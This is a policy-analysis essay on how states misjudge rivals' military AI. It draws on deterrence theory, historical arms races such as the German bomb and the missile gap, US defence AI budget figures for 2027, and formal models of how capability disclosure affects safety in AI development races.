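*Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a November 2026 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, used evidence of that kind. It drew on interviews with naval, air force and army operators from the United States, Taiwan, Japan, India and elsewhere who had dealt directly with the PLA. It concluded that new equipment does not translate directly into effectiveness. Among other weaknesses, the PLA could struggle with dynamic targeting, which means quickly finding and attacking targets that nobody had planned for.

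Target-recognition software can only identify targets for a commander, who must then decide what to do. In the PLA, commanders share authority with political commissars, who may disagree with them. The PLA has also purged many of its operational commanders, and it is unclear whether their replacements are as good at fighting.

Jones and colleagues also described falsified training certificates and evaluation reports. If PLA officers falsify test results for AI systems too, China's leaders may overrate their own AI, and a foreign spy who steals those results will get the same false figures.

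The CSIS study deliberately looked for weaknesses, because its authors thought most work on the PLA dwells on its strengths. The House committees' chairmen want the government to restrict Chinese models, and their report stresses the danger. Someone who read only one of these documents could easily overrate or underrate China. They are compatible, though, because the procurement records are about acquisition and the CSIS study is about effectiveness. The PLA clearly has access to capable models and wants to use them in command systems and cyber operations, but nobody outside China has shown that they would help it win a battle.

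The papers that Reuters reviewed also hint at how Chinese military researchers rate American AI. The researchers chose OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to learn from, and Reuters inferred that Chinese defence institutions see such models as a way to close the gap with American rivals. But these are commercial products, so the choice reveals little about what Beijing thinks of American drones or targeting systems. In public, China rejects the American accusations about distillation and accuses Washington of AI "hegemonism", though it might do so whatever its analysts believe in private.

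### Should a state reveal its AI or hide it?

A state partly controls what its rivals can observe. Some capabilities, unlike a new tank, stop working once an enemy learns about them. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, called these clandestine capabilities. In the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret, fearing that the Soviets would make their submarines quieter. A spy ring told the Soviets anyway, and the United States needed years to recover some of what it lost. But while the tracking was secret, it could not deter anyone, just as Austria-Hungary's secret alliance could not.

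In the island example, the challenger attacks if it thinks the chance of an effective response is below 25%. The defender has a resolve of 40% and a secret AI system that raises its capability from 50% to 80%.

| What the defender does | Chance the challenger believes | What the challenger does | True chance of effective response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the system secret | 20% | Attacks | 32% |
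| Claims to have it but gives no proof | 20% | Attacks | 32% |
| Demonstrates it, and the challenger cannot counter it | 32% | Holds back | 32% |
| Demonstrates it, and the challenger finds a cheap counter | 20% | Attacks | 20% |

In the last row, the defender has to fight anyway, without its advantage. Green and Long therefore advised governments to ask whether a capability is irreplaceable and how easily the rival could counter it. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, an American programme called CANOPY WING was meant to disrupt Soviet command systems. The Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses fairly easily, so the United States had good reason to keep the programme secret. In 1983, the United States revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence radio, to show that Moscow was lying about the airliner it had shot down. The intercepts were useful but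 not unique, and changing the Soviet procedures would have been slow and expensive. Green and Long's later *Conceal or Reveal?* argues that states are more likely to signal a secret capability when it can potentially be duplicated and when they doubt that the rival can counter it.

Much military AI is probably like CANOPY WING, in that revealing it would help a rival counter it. If a rival learns which patterns confuse a recognition program, it can use paint to defeat the program. A large fleet of cheap drones loses less of its value when revealed, because a rival that knows about the drones still has to shoot them down. Software's owner may be able to retrain it in weeks, which is an advantage over submarine tracking.

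A state can sometimes show what a system does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets learn that its stealth aircraft were real and apparently fed them false details about the technology. A 1988 CIA assessment found no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. Partial disclosure can also waste a rival's money. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* discusses revealing just enough to make competitors pay for defences against something they only half understand.

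Secrecy can harm the side that keeps it, even in wartime. Holmes warned that a weapon may underperform if its users never practise with it under realistic conditions. Officials may also know too little about their own side's secret programmes to include them in their plans. Such programmes sometimes appear in classified war games as what one American wargamer called "magic pixie dust", which players have to trust will work.

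### Did Iraq pretend to have weapons?

A state that lacks a capability may want rivals to suspect that it has one. The usual example is Iraq before 2003, which had chemical weapons in the 1980s but had dismantled its programmes by the end of the 1990s. The United States invaded in 2003, claiming that Iraq still had the weapons. After his capture, Saddam Hussein told the FBI that Iraq could not appear weak to its enemies, especially Iran, according to Reuters' *FBI says Saddam's weapons bluff aimed at Iran*. An Iraqi general called the policy "deterrence by doubt".

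Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, built a model of such a policy. A big power has to decide whether to attack a small one, which may have acquired advanced weapons and can refuse inspections. Suppose that fighting those weapons would cost the big power 10, and leaving them in place would cost it 2. If it gains *a* from attacking and puts the chance that the small power is armed at *p*, an attack is worth *a* − 10*p* and waiting is worth −2*p*. It attacks only if

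*a* > 8*p*.

If inspectors show that the small power has nothing, *p* is 0, and a big power with anything to gain will attack. If the small power leaves the big power unsure, with *p* at 25%, a big power that would gain only 1 stays out. Doubt therefore gives an unarmed state some of the protection of real weapons, so it has less reason to build them. That can benefit the big power too. But some attacks will be mistakes. If *p* is 25%, a big power that would gain 4 will attack, and if it then meets real weapons, it ends up at −6 instead of the −2 it would have had by waiting.

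In the model, an armed state has a reason not to show its weapons. The big power fears that it may be facing a "crazy" type, which might share weapons with terrorists. Suppose the big power would lose 12 by leaving such a state armed and 10 by attacking it. If an open display convinced the big power that it faced such a state, it would attack, even with nothing else to gain.

In another version of the model, the big power can ask for inspections by sending a tough message. Only big powers whose decision depends on the answer send it. The most peaceful and the most aggressive have already decided, so they send a conciliatory message and hope that the small power won't arm.

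The model may be sound even though Iraq is a poor example of it. In War on the Rocks' *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*, the historian Samuel Helfont wrote that scholars have found no strategy of "deterrence by doubt" in millions of pages of internal Iraqi records. The general who coined the phrase later retracted it. In the late 1990s, Saddam told his own leadership, "We have nothing; not even one screw", and his government had spent a decade telling the world the same.

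Iraq could not prove that it had disarmed, because it had hidden some weapons after the 1991 Gulf War and then destroyed them in secret, without documentation. In his FBI interviews, Saddam acknowledged that destroying them without supervision was a mistake, according to Battle (2009), in *Saddam Hussein Talks to the FBI*. UN inspectors later demanded a full account of the deception. The agency that had run it also protected Saddam from coups, and the United States had already tried to organise one, so he refused to open the agency to inspectors. American analysts assumed from his refusal that he was hiding weapons.

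*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) found that further admissions were unlikely to get sanctions lifted, and that continued denial would not either. Saddam's fear of Iran may have made him less willing to cooperate, but the internal records are better evidence than the interview he gave in captivity, and they suggest that his denial was true and nobody believed it.

A state would find it even harder to prove that it has no autonomous weapons. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, inspectors never make mistakes. Real inspectors can test a building for traces of chemicals, but they cannot establish that nobody kept a copy of a program, or that a drone which waits for human approval today won't get different software tomorrow.

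### How a theory of deterrence colours the evidence

American analysts misread Saddam's refusal because they misunderstood what he was protecting. Zatsepina (2026) argued in *Waltzing into uncertainty* that Western observers risk a similar error with Russia. She studied Russian doctrine and officials' statements, not the AI systems themselves, so her work shows how misreadings could arise but does not document one.

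The Russian phrase usually translated as "strategic deterrence", *strategicheskoe sderzhivanie*, is closer to "strategic restraining". In Western usage, a state deters mainly by threatening to respond. The Russian idea includes acting early, and it combines nuclear, conventional and information measures in peacetime as well as war. Russia's 2024 nuclear deterrence policy also seeks to keep an adversary unsure of the scale, time and place of retaliation.

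Suppose Moscow announces an AI system for its command posts but gives almost no details, and two analysts each start with a 50% belief that it works. The first assumes that a state with a working system would want to prove it, and would be this vague only 30% of the time, compared with 90% for a state that is bluffing. Her estimate falls to 25%. The second has read Russian doctrine and expects Russia to be this vague 90% of the time whether or not the system works, so his estimate stays at 50%. Their estimates differ only because they disagree about how Russia understands deterrence.

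Russian officials describe Western military AI as a direct threat and stress the need to catch up. Their own concept of deterrence allows for acting early. If they assume a rival would do the same, they could mistake an American system built to speed up defence for preparation to strike first.

Russian military theory also includes "reflexive control", which means shaping what an opponent sees so that the opponent chooses what Russia wants. Analysts therefore have reason to be careful even with detailed evidence about Russian AI, because Moscow may have wanted them to find it.

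## Do mistaken beliefs about rivals drive arms races?

Mistaken beliefs about rivals have helped drive at least two arms build-ups. In the 1940s American scientists raced to build an atomic bomb before Germany, which had decided not to build one. In the late 1950s the United States prepared for hundreds of Soviet missiles when the Soviet Union had only a handful. It is harder to show that a similar mistake explains American spending on military AI, much of which had only been requested as of late 2026.

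### The spiral model and the deterrence model

Jervis set out the spiral model in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. In this model, two states want only to be safe, and one buys weapons out of fear. Its leaders know they have no plans to attack, and they assume the rival knows this too. When the rival buys weapons in reply, they see no innocent reason for it and conclude that the rival is hostile. They arm further, and the rival reasons about them in the same way.

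Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is hostile, and then sees the rival arm. A hostile rival would certainly arm. The government doesn't realise how threatening it looks, so it thinks a peaceful rival would arm only 10% of the time. It now puts the chance of hostility at 81%. In fact, a peaceful rival would be frightened enough to arm 60% of the time, and a government that understood this would put the chance of hostility at 42%.

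The political scientist Andrew Kydd, who restated the spiral model in game theory, showed that states can fall into a spiral without making this error. A rise in the estimated chance of hostility from 30% to 42% may be enough to make a peaceful government arm. But Kydd also argued that careful reasoning tends to move beliefs towards the truth. In the example, a peaceful rival holds back 40% of the time, and the government then knows that it is peaceful. On average, a careful government's estimate of the chance that a peaceful rival is hostile falls from 30% to 25%.

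The deterrence model assumes that the rival really is aggressive, as Germany was in the 1930s. Such a rival arms because it wants to expand, and it demands more or attacks if its opponents fail to arm. The two models therefore imply opposite policies, since restraint calms a frightened rival but encourages an aggressive one.

Governments can learn more about a rival's intentions by holding back in some limited way and seeing whether the rival does the same, though an aggressor may also hold back until it is ready. They can't distinguish an aggressor from a state that wants only security by arming and watching the response, because both arm in reply. It also helps to know whether the rival is building as many weapons as it could, and whether those weapons suit attack better than defence. Much military AI serves both purposes, so it reveals little about intentions.

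### When arming leaves a state worse off

Charles Glaser, another political scientist, argued that arming is sometimes a state's best choice even when its rival will respond. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quotes his description of a suboptimal build-up as one "poorly matched to its security environment". For example, a state that can already defend itself might buy weapons that frighten its rival into buying more, leaving the first state poorer and no safer.

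Arming can be a government's best choice on the evidence it has, even if it is mistaken about the threat. A government can also judge its rival correctly and still choose badly. Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) gives an example of a competition that harmed both sides. Germany's interest in chemical weapons in the First World War came partly from fear of French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides then suffered from gas, and neither army gained much.

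Even a small chance of facing an aggressor can lead everyone to arm. Baliga and Sjöström showed this in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), which predates their model of inspections. In a simple version, each state's cost of arming is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 9.5, and only that state knows its own cost. A state gains 1 if it alone is armed, before subtracting the cost of arming, and loses 10 if it alone is unarmed.

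About one state in 18 has a cost of arming below 1 and will arm whatever its rival does. The small risk of facing such a state makes arming worthwhile for any state whose cost is below 1.5. One state in nine now arms, so states with costs up to 2 arm as well, and this continues until every state arms. Nearly all of them would have preferred that neither side armed.

Cheap talk, meaning statements that a state can make without penalty whether they are true or false, can sometimes stop this. Baliga and Sjöström found that if determined aggressors are rare enough and the two sides can exchange messages first, there is a stable pattern of behaviour in which they almost never race. States that are fairly inclined to arm send a tough message. Everyone else sends a conciliatory one, including the few aggressors, who hope to catch their rivals unarmed. Two conciliatory states can then hold back,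 because the nervous states that would have kept the chain going have identified themselves by sending the tough message. But states can also ignore each other's messages, and then they all arm as before.

### The German atomic bomb

In *Are you really in a race?*, Haydn Belfield, who studies catastrophic risks, uses the atomic bomb as a warning. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938. The physicist Leo Szilard prompted Albert Einstein to sign a letter to President Roosevelt on 2 August 1939 about the possibility of a bomb. Roosevelt approved a serious effort on 9 October 1941, and at its peak the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of American GDP.

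Belfield dates Germany's decision against an effort comparable to the Manhattan Project to June 1942. German planners thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and they needed the workers and materials for other weapons. The historian Mark Walker puts the main decision a few months earlier, when the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late. Small-scale reactor research continued until 1945, but historians broadly agree with Belfield that Germany never attempted a comparable project.

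In November 1944 American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when he learned that the Germans had given up, but almost everyone else stayed, and the United States used the bomb on Japan. Fear of a German bomb therefore explains the project's start much better than its continuation.

Belfield thinks the Manhattan Project may have brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade, but this is a guess. British scientists had concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, so another government might have built one soon after the war even without the project.

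### The missile gap

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, a few weeks after its first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). In November a panel advising President Eisenhower warned of a "missile gap" in the Gaither Report. Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at the RAND research institute, recalled that the Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet ICBMs by 1960 or 1961. That many missiles could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to retaliate.

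Belfield, following Ellsberg, writes that a new American estimate in June 1961 put the number of Soviet ICBMs at only four. The declassified estimates show that the correction happened more slowly.

| Source of the figure | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 |
|---|---|
| American estimate, early 1960 | 140–200 |
| American estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 |
| American estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Ellsberg's figure for the true number | 4 |

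By Ellsberg's count, the United States had about 40 missiles. He reasoned that the Soviet Union could have built many more missiles than it had since its first test, and that the years from 1959 to 1962 were its only chance to gain a lead large enough to disarm the United States in a first strike. Because it had not taken that chance, it looked to him less like a state bent on conquest. The spiral model fits this evidence better than the deterrence model does.

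The mistaken belief in a missile gap created pressure for more American missiles, and Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. It did not start the ICBM programme, which Eisenhower had made a top priority in 1955. Kennedy's administration knew by the end of 1961 that the United States was ahead, but still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. McNamara said in 1967 that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The Air Force wanted the missiles, so, like the Royal Air Force in the 1930s, it had little reason to doubt the threat. In June 1961 it gave the highest estimate of Soviet missile numbers, while the Army and Navy thought the Soviets had only a few.

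Exposing a rival's bluff can also be dangerous. On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the US deputy defense secretary, gave a speech signalling that Washington knew there was no missile gap. Nine days later the Soviet Union carried out the largest nuclear test in history. Belfield describes the test as part of the Soviet response, but Khrushchev had announced it on 17 October, four days before the speech. The speech may still have humiliated Khrushchev and added to the tensions that led to the Cuban crisis.

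Belfield gives two further examples. In the mid-1950s American analysts expected hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers, and the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500, although the Soviet Union produced only 93 of the M-4 bombers at issue. In the 1970s the Soviet Union assumed that the United States would cheat on the treaty banning biological weapons, and secretly built the largest such programme in history, although President Nixon had ended the American one.

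### Were these fears reasonable?

These cases look worse in hindsight than they did at the time. Germany had some of the world's best physicists and was conquering its neighbours. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, which makes much the same argument as Belfield's, accepts that American scientists were right, given what they knew, to press for a bomb in 1942. Einstein later called signing the letter a great mistake, but said the danger of a German bomb gave some justification for it.

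Even a fairly small chance of losing a race can justify entering it. If a government sees a 10% chance that its rival will get a decisive weapon first, and its own programme would prevent the resulting harm, the programme is worthwhile when that harm is more than ten times as great as the programme's expense and any new danger it creates, taken together. Belfield's objection is strongest on the new danger. The mistaken belief in a missile gap is harder to excuse than the one about a German bomb, because the Army and Navy were already disputing the high estimates of Soviet missile numbers.

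Governments sometimes underrate their rivals instead. In July 1949 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb in mid-1950 at the earliest, and most probably in mid-1953. The Soviets tested one on 29 August 1949. On 20 September, before the news had reached all of its analysts, the CIA repeated its forecast. The shock of the Soviet test helped push President Truman to order work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950. An underestimate can delay an arms race and then speed it up once the government discovers its mistake.

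### Is there an AI arms race?

Scharre argued in 2021 that there was no AI arms race, because governments were spending too little on military AI. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race, in which rivalry between two or more states makes their military spending grow abnormally fast. Wallace put normal growth at 4% to 5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10%. One outside estimate put the Pentagon's 2020 spending on AI research and development at roughly $5 billion, or about 0.7% of its budget.

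Scharre preferred to call the competition a security dilemma, and worried that people who believed they were in a race would skip tests. Schedule pressure had already led the developers of the V-22 aircraft to run only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic problem. That problem later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

In his October 2025 interview with Rodriguez, Scharre described the contest as one over adoption. He said the most important task is to work out how to use a technology, as armies once had to do with tanks, rather than to get it first.

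The American budget request for 2027 has overtaken his spending figures. In April 2026 the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, asked for $1.45 trillion. Its *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) lists $58.5 billion for AI and command networks, about 4% of the total, and another $54.0 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025) reports that a year earlier the Pentagon had sought $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy together, including $9.4 billion for aerial drones.

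Drone spending and AI spending overlap only partly. Most of the AI money, $46.0 billion, would go to computing infrastructure. Many drones still have human pilots, and much of the drone money would not buy drones. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the $53.6 billion drone initiative into $16.9 billion for buying unmanned systems, $14.4 billion for defending against them, $13.5 billion for logistics, $4.5 billion for software that lets them work together, and $4.3 billion for people and training.

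### Requested, approved and spent

Most of this money depended on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass some budget bills by a simple majority. The table shows funding for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the office at the centre of the drone plan. The 2026 figure and the request come from Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The later figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*.

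| Stage | Money for the group |
|---|---|
| Received for 2026 | $225.9 million |
| Requested for 2027 through the regular budget | $1.0 billion |
| Requested for 2027 through reconciliation | $53.6 billion |
| Backed by the House and by two congressional committees, by September 2026 | $1.0 billion |
| Added in a Senate committee's bill, November 2026 | $3 billion |

The House's support and the Senate committee's bill did not make the funding law. In October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon was seeking roughly $50 billion in reconciliation money for autonomous and robotic systems. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, treated this as separate from the $53.6 billion. But the Pentagon's documents also put the $53.6 billion in the reconciliation request, so adding the two figures would probably count the same money twice.

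The prospects for that request were poor by November. Mike Rogers, the Republican chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said the full $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). The Pentagon might still protect drone funding by cutting expensive traditional weapons, which its technology chief, Emil Michael, said in June it would consider, as Freedberg reported in *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (2026).

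The Pentagon may take years to spend money that Congress has approved. Almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation law, the government had legally committed only half of the law's defence money, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. That figure covers all the law's defence programmes, many of which have nothing to do with AI.

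If Congress granted the whole 2027 request, American defence spending would rise by 44% in a year, far above Wallace's threshold. Most of the increase would go on things other than military AI, such as munitions and factories. Wallace's definition of an arms race also requires a rival whose spending is growing just as abnormally. China announced a 7.2% rise in its defence budget for 2025, and it publishes no total for military AI. The 2027 request makes Scharre's argument about small sums obsolete, but it does not show that two states are racing.

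### Did beliefs about China cause the spending?

The Department of War gives different reasons for different parts of its request. In its mandatory budget overview, it justifies the drones by citing "lessons learned from recent conflicts". The acting comptroller also pointed to changes on the battlefield, according to DefenseScoop (2026). The department says that a $500 million group of AI projects will help it stay ahead of adversaries. For the $46.0 billion in computing, it cites lasting strategic advantage, but also the waste caused by offices buying separate clusters of chips.

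China matters to the drone plan. The Autonomous Warfare Group took over the Biden administration's Replicator programme, which aimed to buy thousands of cheap drones, particularly for the Pacific. The Senate Appropriations Committee names China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as threats and complains that American forces have been slow to apply lessons from modern battlefields.

Domestic interests are also visible. The Pentagon calls its $16.9 billion budget line for purchases "Asset Purchases and Industrial Signal" because it is meant partly to persuade companies to build factories. Those companies would profit from the orders even if China's drones turned out to be poor.

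A false belief about a rival could still cause some of this spending. The engineer Missy Cummings has pointed out that states can fake advances in AI fairly easily, and others may then spend heavily trying to copy something that does not exist. But beliefs about China alone don't easily explain a rise from $226 million to a request for $54.6 billion in one year, unless officials changed their minds about Chinese AI just as suddenly. The war in Ukraine and the American operations against Iran are more obvious reasons for wanting drones.

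Official justifications for military spending are weak evidence of what caused it, because officials choose reasons they expect Congress to accept. Internal records would be better evidence if they showed that the Pentagon asked for more money after raising its estimate of a Chinese system, or for less after lowering it. The intelligence estimates needed to make this kind of comparison for the missile gap stayed secret for decades.

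## Is an AI race safer when rivals know each other's capabilities?

In the main models, an AI race becomes safer when rivals learn that their capabilities are far apart, and more dangerous when they learn that they are close. The danger in these models is that one racer will cause a disaster by deploying a system before it is safe. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives the example of an AI adviser that wrongly concludes an enemy is about to attack and recommends striking first. More testing would make such an error less likely, but a rival could use the time it takes to get ahead.

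### How a lead pays for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out a simple model of this trade-off. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner then deploys its AI, which works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 therefore runs a 30% risk of disaster.

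Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. If enmity is total (*e* = 1), the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with total enmity know each other's capabilities, which are 1.0 and 0.2. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.9, its score is 0.1, and the weaker team can beat it with a safety level just under 0.1. The weaker team would accept the resulting risk of over 90% because it considers losing as bad as a disaster. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.8, which gives it a score of 0.2, the most the weaker team could reach with no safety. The leader's safety level then equals its lead of 0.8, and the risk of disaster is 20%. If the weaker team's capability were 0.9, the lead would be only 0.1 and the risk would be 90%.

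For other levels of enmity (*e*), the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If *e* is 0.5, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of 0.2, and a lead of 0.5 allows complete safety. The weaker team is less tempted to gamble because it would rather see its rival succeed than cause a disaster.

### What secrecy changes

If each team knows only its own capability, the weakest teams take the most risk. With two teams and total enmity, each chooses a safety level equal to half its capability, up to a maximum of 1. A team with a capability of 1.6 chooses 0.8, and a team with 0.4 chooses 0.2.

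Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that don't even know their own capability. They thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. The table applies their formulas to two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.5.

| Enmity | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
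|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

In both rows, the race is safest when teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own. Such a team has an even chance of winning, so it has a good chance of deploying any unsafe system it builds. A team that knows it is weak will probably lose anyway, so it gives up less by taking risks with safety.

Armstrong and colleagues called their finding an information hazard, a case in which spreading knowledge can do harm. But even in their model, public knowledge is not always worse than private knowledge, as the second row shows. Halving the enmity reduces the risk much more than moving between the last two columns does.

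### When luck also decides the race

In that model, the team with the higher score always wins, however small its advantage. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, argued that research is less predictable than this. They modelled two states racing for a powerful military technology. A state's performance is still its capability minus its safety, but better performance only improves its odds. If a state's performance is ahead by *d*, its chance of winning is

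1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)).

Here *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how reliably a lead in performance brings victory. If *m* is 0, each state is equally likely to win, whatever its performance. As *m* grows without limit, the leading state's probability of winning approaches 1, its value in the earlier model.

The next table applies this model to two states with total enmity that know each other's capabilities.

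| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance of winning with a performance lead of 0.1 | Risk of disaster if capabilities are equal | Risk of disaster if one state's capability is 0.8 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 0% | 9% |
| 4 | 60% | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 73% | 80% | 35% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 20% |

When capabilities are equal, each state chooses complete safety if decisiveness (*m*) is 2 or less, and a safety level of 2/*m* otherwise. When decisiveness is low, cutting safety hardly improves a state's odds of winning, so it isn't worth the risk. When it is high, a small cut can win the race, and each state expects its rival to make one.

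Disclosure therefore has two opposite effects. If *m* is 10, states that learn they are equally capable accept a risk of 80%, while states that learn they are far apart accept 35%. The overall effect depends on how often rivals turn out to be close and how strongly they react. In one set of calculations by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with enmity at 0.9 and capabilities ranging from 0 to 1.44, public knowledge was safer than private knowledge when *m* was below about 6 and more dangerous just above it. When *m* is 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65% chance of winning.

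Luck affects the two kinds of race differently because the danger comes from different states. When capabilities are public, most of the danger comes from close rivals. They gain the most from cutting corners in a decisive race, so they quickly become more careful as luck matters more. When capabilities are private, most of the danger comes from weak states, which can't tell whether their rival is weak too. More luck helps these states win, and they become more careful only slowly. A race in which states don't know even their own capabilities is at least as safe as one in which each state knows only its own, however decisive the race is.

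In an extension of the model, the loser's tests can also contribute to a disaster. Each state's own safety measures still slow it down, but it shares more of their benefit with its rival, so both states choose less safety.

### Is military AI a decisive race?

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in research and high near the end, or when a new technology is a small improvement on an old one. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States sharply increased its spending. It tested a bomb in 1945. The physicist Edward Teller had worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and although his colleagues had shown that this was very unlikely, some remained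 nervous until the test.

This fits the model, but the United States also entered the war in December 1941, which gave it another reason to hurry.

Some military AI projects are probably decisive in this sense. If two states are improving the same kind of target-recognition software, both know roughly what works, and more engineers and computing power should bring better results. But such projects may also matter less. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that states are unlikely to cut many corners for a slightly better tank or fighter, because losing that race would do them little harm. In their model, a state that would be harmed little by losing has low enmity, even towards a bitter rival. Public knowledge is most dangerous when a technology is both predictable enough for a small lead to settle the race and powerful enough that losing would be a disaster. A general-purpose AI that could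 plan and run military operations might meet both conditions, but a better drone camera would not.

### Do past races fit the model?

Emery-Xu and colleagues chose four historical cases, one for each combination of public or private knowledge and a large or small capability gap. In the missile gap, their case of private knowledge and a large gap, the United States wrongly believed it was far behind and built missiles quickly. Most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty know they are far behind the nuclear powers and have not tried to catch up.

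The Space Race is an example of rivals learning that they are close in capability. President Eisenhower did not make speed a priority in the American satellite programme until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The United States then failed to launch a satellite in December 1957 and succeeded in January 1958. South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear weapons. It finished its first in 1979 and had built five more by 1990, and no rival raced against it.

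These cases illustrate the model but do not test it well. They mostly show how fast states built things and give little evidence of how much safety the states gave up. States also stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty for other reasons, including the nuclear technology they receive and the retaliation they would face if they built a bomb. The missile case also fits the model poorly, because the United States kept building missiles after it learned it was ahead.

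### What happens when a state overrates its rival?

Emery-Xu and colleagues write that a state may put too much into capability, and so raise the risk, if it overestimates its rival, citing a 2021 version of the model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe. In the 2022 version, neither state can overestimate its rival because each can see how much the other knows. But that version does show how a state behaves when it is behind, and a state that wrongly thinks it is behind would have the same reasons to act that way.

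In the 2022 model, two states learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy the best version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. If enmity is high and the lagging state has a reasonable chance of winning with what it has, it deploys early and accepts the danger. If it catches up, it can become more careful, because it can match its earlier performance more safely. So a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. But if the lagging state is so far behind that even a gamble would probably fail, it holds back.

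Suppose a state values victory at 0, a disaster at −1 and losing at −0.8. If it deploys now, it has a 40% chance of winning and a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and otherwise its rival wins. Deploying is therefore worth −0.5 on average. The state thinks its rival is well ahead and gives itself only a 10% chance of winning if it waits, which makes waiting seem worth −0.72, so it deploys. In fact the two are level, and waiting would have given it a 50% chance of winning safely, worth −0.4 on average. The state has taken a 10% risk of disaster because it overestimated its rival.

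A leader can make a similar error in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Suppose a leader with a capability of 1.0 thinks its rival is at 0.9, but the rival is really at 0.2. With total enmity, the leader cuts its safety to 0.1 and runs a 90% risk, when it could have won at a 20% risk.

Underrating a close rival can reduce the danger, though not to the leader's benefit. If the leader thinks its rival's capability is 0.2 when it is really 0.9, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8. A rival that understands the mistake can win with a safety level just under 0.7, so the risk of disaster is about 30%. The risk would have been 90% if both had known the truth.

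### Knowing what a rival is doing

A state may know how capable its rival is without knowing whether the rival is rushing. Several recent models deal with knowledge of whether a rival is rushing. They concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks.

In the RAND report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that agree about the benefits and dangers of AGI. Each chooses between normal and accelerated development without seeing the other's choice. If either accelerates, both face the risks of a more dangerous AGI.

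Suppose coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2. Accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first by 30 percentage points, whatever its rival does, which is worth 2.4. But if either country accelerates, both suffer the same harm. If that harm is 1, both countries accelerate, although both would do better if neither did. If the harm is 4, a country will hold back if it is sure its rival will too. But if the rival accelerates, both will suffer the harm anyway, and holding back only reduces the country's chance of coming first. It should therefore hold back only if it thinks there is more than a 60% chance that its rival will do the same.

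Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation needs a shared view of the danger and a way to verify each side's conduct. In this example, inspectors who raised a country's confidence from 50% to 70% would change its decision, even if they learned nothing about its rival's capabilities.

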